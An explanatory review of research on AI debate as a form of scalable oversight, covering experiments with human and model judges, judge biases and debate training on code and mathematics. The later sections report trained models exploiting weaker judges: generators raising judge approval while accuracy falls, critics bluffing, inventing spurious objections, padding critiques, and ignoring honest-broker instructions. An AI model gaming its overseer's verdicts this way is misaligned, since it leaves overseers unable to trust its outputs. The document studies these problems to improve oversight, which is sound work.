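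The experiment used 976 competitive programming problems, where a solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. An answer is correct only if every cell is right.

Accuracy would have been a misleading score because most of the solutions were correct. They used macro-F1, which starts with a separate score for each of the two labels:

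$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

For the label "correct", $TP$ is the number of solutions the judge rightly labelled correct, $FP$ the number it wrongly labelled correct, and $FN$ the number of correct solutions it rejected. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". One of the proposers solved 74% of the programming problems. A judge who approved all its solutions would be 74% accurate but have a macro-F1 of 0.42, because the F1 score for "incorrect" would be zero.

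| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate over open consultancy (macro-F1 points) | Correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
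| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped on three pairings and had no detectable effect on the other two, where the data rule out a gain of more than about three to five points. It helped mainly by making the judge better at rejecting wrong solutions. With the Claude models, for example, the judge approved a wrong solution in 28% of all cases after consultancy and in 18.5% after debate. It rarely rejected a right one after either. The extra text doesn't seem to explain the gain. When Elasky and colleagues added a second adviser with its own solution on two of the code pairings, the judge did no better on one and significantly worse on the other.

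### What the critic has to add

Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says.

The test for the first part compared the critic's agree-or-disagree decisions with the verdicts of a judge who had seen the solution but no arguments. On the three pairings where debate helped, the critic had a higher macro-F1 than this judge, and judges who heard the critic scored within three points of it. On the other two, the critic did slightly worse than the judge with the gpt-oss pairing and 0.7 points better with the smaller Qwen pairing.

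For debate to help, it is not enough that models are better at checking solutions than at producing them, because a critic who is good at checking is of little use to a judge who is just as good. All five debaters were better at checking, solving between 60% and 74% of the problems and scoring between 76% and 91% as verifiers, but debate still failed on some pairings.

Elasky and colleagues also replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters, and had it judge the existing transcripts. Macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while macro-F1 after debate stayed at about 0.83. With the stronger judge, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3.

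Debate's gain over consultancy also depended on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to build its own test before deciding. When Elasky and colleagues removed these and similar instructions, the smaller judge did better after consultancy and about the same after debate, so the gain halved to 7.3 points. They treat this as the more reliable figure for that pairing.

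A programming problem about trees shows how the judge can check the critic's claims. The program had to build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected only totals below $n$, but the smallest possible total is $2n - 1$. Without a critic, the judge traced the program through the examples in the problem statement, which all worked, and approved it. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge rederived it, made up a test with a total that was too small, and found that the program handled it incorrectly.

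In the gpt-oss pairing, a critic noticed that another program failed when the input was zero, printing 4 instead of 1. The judge replied that the program had a special case for zero that printed 1, and approved the solution with 99% confidence. The program had no such special case. The judge had everything it needed to catch the mistake, but it treated the critic's objection as a claim to summarise or dismiss and never worked out what the program would print.

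Kenton and colleagues had found something similar when they read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had picked the wrong answer. The judge's own errors in logic caused 11 of the failures. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument.

Simply believing the critic wouldn't be safe either. On the code problems, critics rejected a correct solution in 3% to 11% of all debates. One critic traced a program by hand, left out a step, and reported that the program gave the wrong output. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace.

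The condition fits the results, but five pairings are very few. Elasky and colleagues call it a hypothesis that their experiments support well, and they note that the pairings where debate helped also had the most capable models. Both parts of the condition failed on the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show that the judge's checking matters separately. Even a judge who blindly copied the critic would have gained nothing in those pairings, because the critic was no better than the judge. Claude Opus read the transcripts to measure the rates of checking, and no human readers did the same for comparison.

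### One objection was usually enough

Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. Elasky and colleagues ran a version in which the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement. On the three pairings where debate helped, its verdicts matched those of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. The researchers suggest that anyone who only needs a verdict could save money by having one independent critic check the solution once. Longer exchanges might still be useful for training debaters, but the researchers didn't test this.

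This fits what Kenton and colleagues found when they cut the number of rounds, but it may be specific to questions like these. If a critic gives an input on which a program fails, there isn't much left to say, but in ethics a counterexample rarely ends the argument. For example, someone might think the last ventilator should go to the patient who will live longest, and a critic might object that this always puts older patients last. The first person might then add an exception, or accept the consequence and explain why it is fair. A judge who stopped after the first objection would miss that reply.

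### When the question has more than one reading

Ambiguous questions caused problems in both studies. Kenton and colleagues read 12 failed debates about popular misconceptions. In six of them, the question itself was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by interpreting it in a way that supported the debater's answer.

Elasky and colleagues found a worse case in BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks. In an earlier experiment, judges had approved 90% of the wrong solutions after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues traced the increase to faults in the tasks. One task called for a series covering a range of dates, with both end dates explicitly included. The range from 1 to 10 January therefore has ten days, but the hidden test expected nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten and the judge sensibly agreed, but all three were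 wrong according to the answer key.

A review of the whole set found at least one flaw in 57% of the tasks, most often a description with two or more reasonable readings. The reviewers rewrote the descriptions or tests of 768 tasks and dropped four that they couldn't repair without changing the problem.

They could do this because they could read the description, run the test and see that the two disagreed. If judges of a moral debate mostly reached a verdict the experimenters thought was wrong, the debate might have misled the judges, or the experimenters might be mistaken.

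### Moral arguments with nothing hidden

Most moral arguments resemble these experiments more than the ones with a hidden story. In the ventilator case, for example, the judge can read the same records and hospital policy as the debaters. The evidence from code and puzzles suggests that debate would help if the debaters were better at moral reasoning than the judge and the judge tested their arguments properly. Elasky and colleagues hope debate can break a vague judgement into smaller claims that are easier to evaluate, but they haven't tested this outside code and logic.

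A judge can check some parts of a moral argument much as it would check a program. It can see whether a principle contradicts something the debater said earlier, or work out which patient the principle would favour. But the judge must then decide whether that result is acceptable. A program's output either meets the task's requirements or doesn't, while two careful judges may agree on what a principle implies and disagree about whether that counts against it.

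It is even harder to say what would make one critic better than another. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a 2024 talk, Julian Michael argued that debaters need to understand a person's values to know which arguments are relevant, and that people's values differ too much for one debater to suit everyone. If he is right, a critic that is very useful to one judge might not help another at all.

Elasky and colleagues could measure their critics' advantage because they could check solutions against hidden tests and finished grids. On a moral question, researchers can count how often the critic and the judge disagree, and how often the judge gives way. They can't tell from those counts whether the critic had better judgement or was only more persuasive, because the critic's advantage is a difference in scores, and scoring requires an answer key.

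## Judges who start with strong beliefs or biases

Most people who judge a moral debate will already have a view on the question. By contrast, the judges in the QuALITY experiments knew nothing about the stories, and the models that judged code had no stake in whether a program worked. A few recent studies used factual questions on which judges already held beliefs, some of them false, and measured whether debate corrected them. These studies are closer to moral disagreement than the earlier experiments, but their questions still have known answers.

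It is hard to study judges with strong beliefs using questions with known answers, because reliable answers are scarce on the subjects people feel most strongly about. Carro and colleagues point out that an experiment on such a subject could show that debate changed people's beliefs, but this wouldn't necessarily mean that their judgement had improved. Researchers have had to compromise, either by finding checkable claims within a controversial subject or by using subjects on which people have only a weak hunch.

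### Sceptics and believers on COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used 121 claims about the pandemic that experts had checked against scientific papers. One was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges. Half had mainstream views, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

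Each judge said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then spent three rounds with either two debaters or a single consultant, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and could ask questions in each round. Afterwards they answered again. The models could cite web pages that the judges couldn't open, and the researchers had included misinformation so that the false side had something to cite.

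| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points (not significant, p = 0.2) |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Its lead over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. When a consultant argued against a correct answer, mainstream judges gave up that answer 60% of the time and sceptics 39%. This may be because people who trust experts also tend to trust an adviser who cites sources, but that is only a guess.

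The sceptics were nearly as accurate as the mainstream judges before the debates, so someone's general view of the pandemic evidently did little to predict whether they would get a specific claim right. The sceptics judged individual claims somewhat better after the debates, but that does not mean their outlook changed. They may have remained just as doubtful about vaccines.

Much of debate's lead came from judges keeping answers that were already right. Among judges who started at least 70% confident, 13% of those with the right answer abandoned it after a debate, compared with 27% after a consultancy. Of the confident judges who started with the wrong answer, 33% corrected it after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, a difference that could easily be chance. These results give no evidence that debate corrects confident, mistaken people better than a single adviser does.

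This is a problem for moral questions, where confident judges are common. If a researcher ran the same experiment on the ethics of abortion, judges might also change their minds less often after a debate than after hearing one adviser. With COVID-19 claims, researchers could use the answer key to see that this was mostly good, because the judges were keeping correct answers. Abortion has no answer key, so nobody could tell whether the judges were resisting bad arguments or ignoring good ones.

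Debate also improved calibration. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score,

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

where $c_i$ is the judge's confidence in an answer, as a fraction, and $o_i$ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better, and a judge who always reports 50% scores 0.25. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. Judges in both formats were still overconfident, especially when they reported more than 80%.

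The order of the sessions and the choice of judges seriously weaken the comparison with consultancy. The consultancy sessions came first, and the researchers then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more careful on average, and they had practised. Accuracy at the start was similar in both sets of sessions, which is somewhat reassuring, but careful judges may gain more from any discussion. The rise from 63.2% to 70.1% is more trustworthy than the ten-point lead because it compares the same judges before and after the debates.

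### How much of a gain is a return to chance

Carro and colleagues reported a larger improvement. Their debates covered ten topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Each judge first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. The judge then chose between two more specific statements. A judge who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and prefer the false alternative that the government funded some research and gave up.

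The five experiments included 507 people. In the main debate condition, 92 people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 people who questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Guessing at random would be right half the time, so more than half of the 16-point gain only brought the debate group up to chance. The group started below chance partly because the researchers balanced the sample so that about half the judges held the false general belief, which tends to lead people to the wrong specific answer. The consultancy group was less evenly split and started ten points higher. After the sessions, the two groups were nine points apart, but with so few people in each, that gap could well be random variation.

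A judge who is reliably wrong can also improve just by becoming confused. If a debate left everyone guessing, accuracy would rise towards 50% among judges with a false belief and fall towards it among those with a true one. Instead, accuracy rose in both groups, from 61.7% to 70.2% among judges with the true general belief and from 20.0% to 44.4% among those with the false one. Of the 54 judges who started with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one, while only four of the 38 who started with the right answer gave it up. So the debates seem to have conveyed something true, although neither belief group's gain was statistically significant alone.

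Two other groups read the same kind of debate before a discussion, and both started near 50% accuracy. One gained 11 points from the debate and the other gained 4. Across all three groups, a total of 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. This is probably a fairer estimate of the effect than the headline figure.

Judges with a false belief remained below 50% in every format the researchers tried. The debates usually left them undecided or still wrong, even though their beliefs were weak to begin with. The researchers deliberately chose unfamiliar topics, and judges' average confidence in their answers before the debate was 58 out of 100, whereas most people would be more confident in their views on euthanasia.

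Another experiment tested whether a correction would carry over to a related question. Judges read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original claim before the debate. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the result was not significantly better than chance. Knowing whether it does would be useful because people often argue about a moral case to change someone's mind about a principle.

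Carro and colleagues took the true statements in their answer key from reliable sources but did not have experts check them. One general statement they count as true is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs. Whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ, so some of the judges with a "false belief" on that topic may just have had a stricter definition.

### Votes, discussions and confidence

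If one judge is easily misled, several might do better. Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and combining their verdicts. The majority verdict was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence, accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it, the highest accuracy for human judges in any of the experiments.

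Part of this larger gain is arithmetic. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability $p$, their majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If three judges vote independently and each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right 65% of the time when $p$ is 60%, but only 35% when $p$ is 40%. Voting therefore makes a group more accurate than its members when they are usually right and less accurate when they are usually wrong. In these experiments, individual members gained 13 points in accuracy from the debates and groups gained 19. Groups in which most members held the false general belief still reached only 42% accuracy.

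Nobody knows whether $p$ is above or below one half for a moral question. A majority of judges in 1750 might well have approved of slavery after hearing both sides, in which case a larger jury would have been more likely to approve of it.

After reading a debate, some judges discussed it in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes. Their average confidence rose from 66 to 71, but their accuracy hardly changed, going from 63.0% to 62.2%. Consultancy also raised people's confidence, from 57 to 73, without making them more accurate.

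Confidence was still somewhat informative after a debate. Counting only verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 raised accuracy from 61% to 74%. But this pattern may not hold elsewhere, so confidence may not be a reliable substitute for a missing answer key. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), a study of detective stories, judges who gave the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time.

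### A flat average can hide opposite changes

Carro and colleagues also used language models as judges. Most of the models already knew the facts, so the researchers gave them a true or false general belief in their instructions. When the judge was Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier and weaker Anthropic model than the debaters, debate appeared to have almost no effect on average accuracy, which went from 52.3% to 50.8%. The effect looks different when the results are split by belief.

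| Format | Judge given a true belief | Judge given a false belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 88.9% → 96.5% | 14.6% → 5.6% | 51.8% → 51.0% |
| Consultancy | 92.0% → 75.0% | 11.0% → 21.0% | 51.5% → 48.0% |

After a debate, the model moved further towards whatever it had been told to believe. This made it more accurate when the belief was true and less accurate when it was false, and these effects cancelled out. The changes were not statistically significant on the debated claim, but they were larger and significant on related claims. Consultancy had the opposite effect, because the model tended to agree with its only adviser whatever it had been told to believe.

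People with false beliefs did not react this way, and nor did some models. GPT-5.2 judges given opposite beliefs moved apart, as Claude Sonnet 4 judges did, but debate made GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro more accurate whichever belief they had been given. Gemini's accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. When the models had no assigned belief, debate helped GPT-5.2 a little, made no significant difference to most of the other large models, and cut the accuracy of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B from 72% to 48%.

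It's also unclear whether a model told to believe something believes it in any useful sense. The models had instructions to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that never changed its view might have been unpersuaded, or it might have been following the instruction to answer from that view.

Rahman and colleagues found a related problem when they gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges. It was right in 78.5% of debates when the debaters also knew this profile, compared with 69.8% without one. But it agreed with the verdicts of the people it was imitating only 66% of the time, no more than it did without a profile (68%). This should discourage anyone who hopes to use simulated people to judge moral debates, where a good imitation is most of what one could ask for. *AI Debaters are More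 Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), which tested moral dilemmas, found that prior beliefs also played a significant role in its model judge's verdicts.

Model judges on panels tended to conform to the majority. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a judge in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time and a judge in the majority 8% of the time. If the panel had to reach a consensus, these figures were 54% and 5%, and the panel's accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority gave up correct answers somewhat more often than wrong ones, even though those with true beliefs had been more confident.

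Seven judges from five different models improved their accuracy from 58% to 64% by discussing the debate, while seven copies of the same model got slightly worse. The researchers also gave the mixed judges different demographic profiles, so it's hard to know which kind of variety helped. On a moral question, an observer could still count how often judges in the minority give way, and would have good reason to distrust a consensus reached that way.

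### When the judge knows what the model thinks

An opinion about the AI can also bias a judge. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew which answer a model favoured and had been told that the model was usually but not always right. This is realistic, because people who check an AI system's work will often have seen its answer.

In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and an invented language called Lojban, with help from a chatbot that was right on three questions out of four. Half of them first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a very short debate. Their overall accuracy was 73%, not significantly better than the 69% for the others. Both groups would have done slightly better by always trusting the chatbot. But on the questions the chatbot got wrong, people who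 had read both arguments were clearly more accurate. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the result matches Kenton and colleagues' finding with model judges that hearing the other side helps most when the advice is wrong.

In the second experiment, 106 people had much more time: they saw GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions, researched it online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final probability. Half of them also got a list of points to check, written by the model, but the list didn't help. Both groups became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Paying some participants $15 for each correct answer didn't prevent this. Ten other people who worked without AI were right 73% of the time, about the same as everyone else.

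Recchia and colleagues think people counted anything that supported part of the model's answer as support for its conclusion. They warn that judges may show the same bias when they only guess what a model would say. A debate with two anonymous sides could hide the model's preference, but the judge may already have asked the same model about euthanasia and could guess which side it prefers. Deferring to the model is harder to justify on euthanasia than on a factual question, because it has no track record of correct answers about euthanasia.

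### The same evidence, argued differently

Liu and colleagues tested whether the style of an argument could change the verdict when the evidence stayed the same. They generated debates about four detective stories in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both sides had to stick to the facts of the story. They then made versions in which one side's arguments were designed to exploit a common bias, altering the true and false sides equally often so that the changes favoured neither overall.

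Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit. 67% of judges chose the first speaker's side when the researchers had altered that speaker's case, and 50% did when they had altered the second speaker's. On average, an alteration raised the share of judges choosing the altered side by 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002), which is half of that gap. The four kinds of alteration had similar estimated effects, between 7 and 11 points, but none was statistically significant when tested separately.

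This is good evidence that presentation can move verdicts, since the researchers had registered their hypothesis in advance. But they kept an altered version of a debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the altered side and none away from it. A random choice of rhetorical tricks would probably have had less effect. Altering the first speaker's case also did not seem to win it any extra votes, since 71% of judges chose the first speaker in the unaltered debates. The shift came from the debates in which the second speaker's case had been altered. Only 72 people judged an unaltered debate, though, so this pattern may be noise.

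Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the unaltered debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. The true side spoke first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two. Some stories were much harder than others, so the gap may have as much to do with differences in difficulty as with speaking order.

About 30% of the judges who read an altered debate could say afterwards which side had been altered. These judges chose that side less often than the other judges did (48% against 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit. This makes sense because the altered side was right half the time, so a judge who distrusted its slick arguments would sometimes reject a correct one.

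What a judge paid attention to may have mattered more. In a story about a stolen necklace, 29 of the 34 judges who explained their choice by physical evidence were right, but only 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons were. One important clue was the marks the culprit's heels left in the carpet. Moral debates involve plenty of facts, but rarely one that identifies the right answer like this.

### Debate can correct judges and mislead them

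Judges can become more accurate on average and still be swayed by style. Rahman and colleagues, like Carro and colleagues, gave the debaters on both sides the same instructions. Neither side had much of a rhetorical advantage, so these two studies measured how much being right helps a debater. Liu and colleagues measured how much style helps by giving one side an advantage in style and balancing it across true and false answers.

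The two effects are about the same size. If only the wrong side had a stylistic advantage worth 8.6 points, accuracy in the COVID-19 debates would fall from 70% to about 61.5%, slightly below the judges' accuracy before the debates. In Carro and colleagues' three groups combined, it would fall from 59% to 50%. This is only an illustration, because the studies used different judges and questions, but it shows that debate's benefit depends on the wrong side not having the stylistic advantage.

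Both debaters want to win, so both should end up using whatever rhetoric works, and the advantage might cancel out. But a debater defending a false answer has fewer good arguments, and so more reason to look for other ways of winning. These experiments can't show whether rhetoric helps the false side more, because their debaters were following instructions rather than learning from the judges' verdicts.

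Liu and colleagues' main estimate requires only a record of which side had been altered and which side the judge chose, not the culprit's identity, so researchers could measure the same kind of effect on a moral question. They would first have to decide what counts as style. In a detective story, making a speech longer or more technical doesn't change the evidence. But in the ventilator case, a debater might describe how frightened one of the patients is. Some judges would call this a mere appeal to emotion, while others would say that the patient's fear is one of the things they are supposed to consider.

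## Training models to win debates

In most experiments so far, the debaters were people, or models following instructions, so they had little chance to learn what misleads a particular judge. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, and a model trained on its own debates will learn whatever wins verdicts, which could be better reasoning or better rhetoric. In the few experiments that have trained models this way, answers usually became somewhat more accurate, but critics also tended to exploit the judge when the rules let them.

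### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In debate training, the reward comes from the judge's verdict. The judge is normally another language model, because training requires far more verdicts than people could give. The experimenters use the answer key only to check whether the model's answers are getting better, not to set the reward.

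Suppose a model answers a fraction $p$ of questions correctly, and the judge accepts a share $a$ of its right answers and a share $b$ of its wrong ones. Its average reward is then

$$\bar{r} = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

The model can raise $\bar{r}$ by getting more answers right, as long as the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. It can also exploit the judge by making its wrong answers more convincing, which raises $b$ and therefore $\bar{r}$. A developer without an answer key sees only $\bar{r}$ and can't tell which is happening.

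Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics, with a judge reading each solution and no opponent. In one pairing, the share of the model's solutions to new problems that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. Accuracy on new problems didn't rise by more than four points in any of the 12 pairings of model and judge. When Wang used the answer key as the reward instead, the larger model gained about five points, so it had room to improve. The smaller model made no detectable gain even with the answer key, so its lack of progress can't be attributed to the judges.

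Judges that were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones were generally fooled less, but even the best judge accepted solutions more often while accuracy stayed flat. This exploitation may not be inevitable. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) retested a well-known result of this kind with a more realistic set-up, and the exploitation disappeared and accuracy rose above 70%.

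### Early results with a hidden text

The first debate training experiments used QuALITY questions, with the story hidden from the judge. At Anthropic, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained versions of Claude 2 to write an opening argument for each answer without seeing the other side's argument. The reward was how strongly the judge preferred the debater's answer to the alternative. The debaters became more persuasive, and judge accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%.

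Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, using the answer key, so the two figures compare an early version of the judge with a later one. The improvement may not be due to training the debaters, since stronger debaters had no strong effect on judge accuracy. The judge does seem to have learned something about weighing arguments, because another judge, trained on the same questions without the arguments, stayed at about 67%. But nobody could train a judge on the right answers to moral questions.

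In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo to judge debates, using verdicts that people had given in the experiments by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues. They then kept this judge fixed while they trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, by having it debate copies of itself. At each turn the model wrote two speeches, and the experimenters continued the debate from each one. They trained the model to prefer whichever speech left the judge more confident in the answer the model was defending.

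During training, the model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. The judge was four points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the same model before self-play. Training a consultant in a similar way made it more convincing but didn't make the judge more accurate.

Part of the reason seems to be that the trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. Rebuttals seem to have mattered little, since the judge was right 77% of the time in debates and 75% when it read side by side the cases of two consultants who hadn't seen each other's. A moral debate with no hidden facts would depend much more on the debaters answering each other's arguments.

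Unlike Radhakrishnan's method, this one could in principle work for moral questions, because a developer can train a judge on people's verdicts on moral debates. However, some of the people whose verdicts Arnesen and colleagues used had learned to judge with an answer key, because Michael and colleagues had shown them the right answer after every session.

### A generator and a critic

A team at Google DeepMind, including several researchers from the 2024 study of weak judges, ran a larger experiment on competition mathematics. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one debater, the generator, solves a problem, and the other, the critic, responds to the solution. The same Gemini 2.5 Flash model plays both roles, with different instructions for each, and trains in both at once. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the exchange and decides whether the final answer is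 correct.

The judge votes eight times on each solution. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, $r$, and the critic's is $1-r$. The judge doesn't change during training. On its own, it could solve about 67% of the problems set aside for testing. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model was supervising a stronger one for most of the training. The researchers compared this setup with training the generator alone, using either the judge's votes or the answer key as the reward.

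| What the researchers trained | Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | Judge's votes | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Generator and critic | Judge's votes | 74.7% | Accuracy held steady |
| Generator alone | Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's votes alone and training on the key:

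$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45$$

This percentage makes a two-point gain sound larger than it is. The comparison is based on three training runs without a critic, four with one, and one with the key. The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

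They considered the difference after the peak more important. To measure how informative the judge's verdicts were, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient. In the symbols of the reward formula above, it is

$$\text{MCC} = (a-b)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{\bar{r}(1-\bar{r})}}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the share of all solutions that the judge accepts. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict matches the key and 0 if the judge accepts wrong answers as often as right ones. When the generator trained alone, the coefficient fell steadily while the reward rose. The judge's written evaluations also shrank, from about 3,000 words to 500, and became more superficial. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer.

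The reward influenced the models more than their instructions did. The researchers usually told the critic to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded, and it behaved just like critics told to attack. In another test, they told the generator to give wrong answers. It learned to ignore this and solve the problems, probably because that was the easier way to win.

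That second result is reassuring for mathematics, where a correct solution is hard to refute. On a moral question, the same pressure would push a model towards whatever answer the judge accepts after hearing objections, and telling the model to be honest might not prevent this for long.

Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals didn't improve verdicts, but left open whether they might be useful in training. The DeepMind team found no benefit from letting the generator reply to the critic when they used the standard judge. They then weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The reply did help this weaker judge, whose accuracy nearly matched what the standard judge had achieved with a critique alone. But in the transcripts, the critic often bluffed and the generator became more aggressive in reply.

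### Why the critic needed a word limit

The blog post for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that in early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. The judge was biased towards long critiques, whether or not they identified a real mistake, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward if it went over. Accuracy was similar with all three limits. They think debate training will probably produce a critic that exploits the judge unless developers restrict the debaters in some way.

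A word limit can also stop the critic from making a good objection, because some errors take more than 150 words to explain to a weaker judge. This could be a bigger problem in ethics. To object to a rule for allocating ventilators, a critic might have to describe a case, show what the rule implies, and explain why adding the obvious exception doesn't fix the rule. Under a tight limit, the critic would do better with objections the judge already finds intuitive.

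In the blog post, the team compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. Users would see only the generator's first answer, so the team accept that the critic may lie as long as the generator improves. But they were disappointed by how often the critic relied on superficial attempts to persuade the judge.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on mathematics, also with a weaker judge. Their critics learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, but the generator still became more accurate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes the difference in results mainly to the problems. Wells and colleagues used easier ones, and their model could solve most of them before training. The model was also already good at judging solutions, so it had little left to learn as a critic. The DeepMind team think this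 is why Wells and colleagues had to handicap the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, a few hundred words. The DeepMind experiment used harder problems and more capable models.

This explanation makes sense, since a critic facing mostly correct solutions has few real mistakes to point out and can win only by inventing some. But it can't be complete, because DeepMind's own critic exploited the judge on the harder problems until the team limited its word count. The two experiments also differed in models and training methods. Neither team varied the difficulty and the word limit separately, so it's hard to say how much each contributed.

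It's also unclear whether the critic has to be trained at all. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) by selecting among outputs, which takes much less compute than training. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. The researchers calculated how accurate the generator would be if it, the critic, or both favoured the outputs that worked best on the judge. On coding problems, favouring the solutions that the judge liked best made the generator less accurate, and adding a critic fixed this. Favouring the strongest critiques made almost no further difference.

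The DeepMind team instead found that debate with an untrained critic did no better than having no critic. One possible reason is that selection applies less pressure than training. Selection can only pick out tricks that a model already uses occasionally, while a model in training can discover a trick that works on every problem, and an untrained critic may not know how to respond to it. Both findings are tentative, since Arcadia Alignment's main results come from 28 problems and DeepMind's runs with an untrained critic were preliminary.

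### Knowing when to stop

If the DeepMind team had used the answer key to stop training at peak accuracy when the generator trained alone, they would have ended up only two points below debate. Without a key, they would have had no obvious reason to stop, because the reward kept rising after accuracy started to fall. They could have stopped early to be safe, but they wouldn't have known how much improvement they were giving up.

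If accuracy levels off instead of falling, training for too long does little harm. For questions without an answer key, the stable curve therefore matters more than the two-point gain. Accuracy also took more training steps to peak with debate, so a developer who stopped early out of caution might lose more of the benefit with debate than without it.

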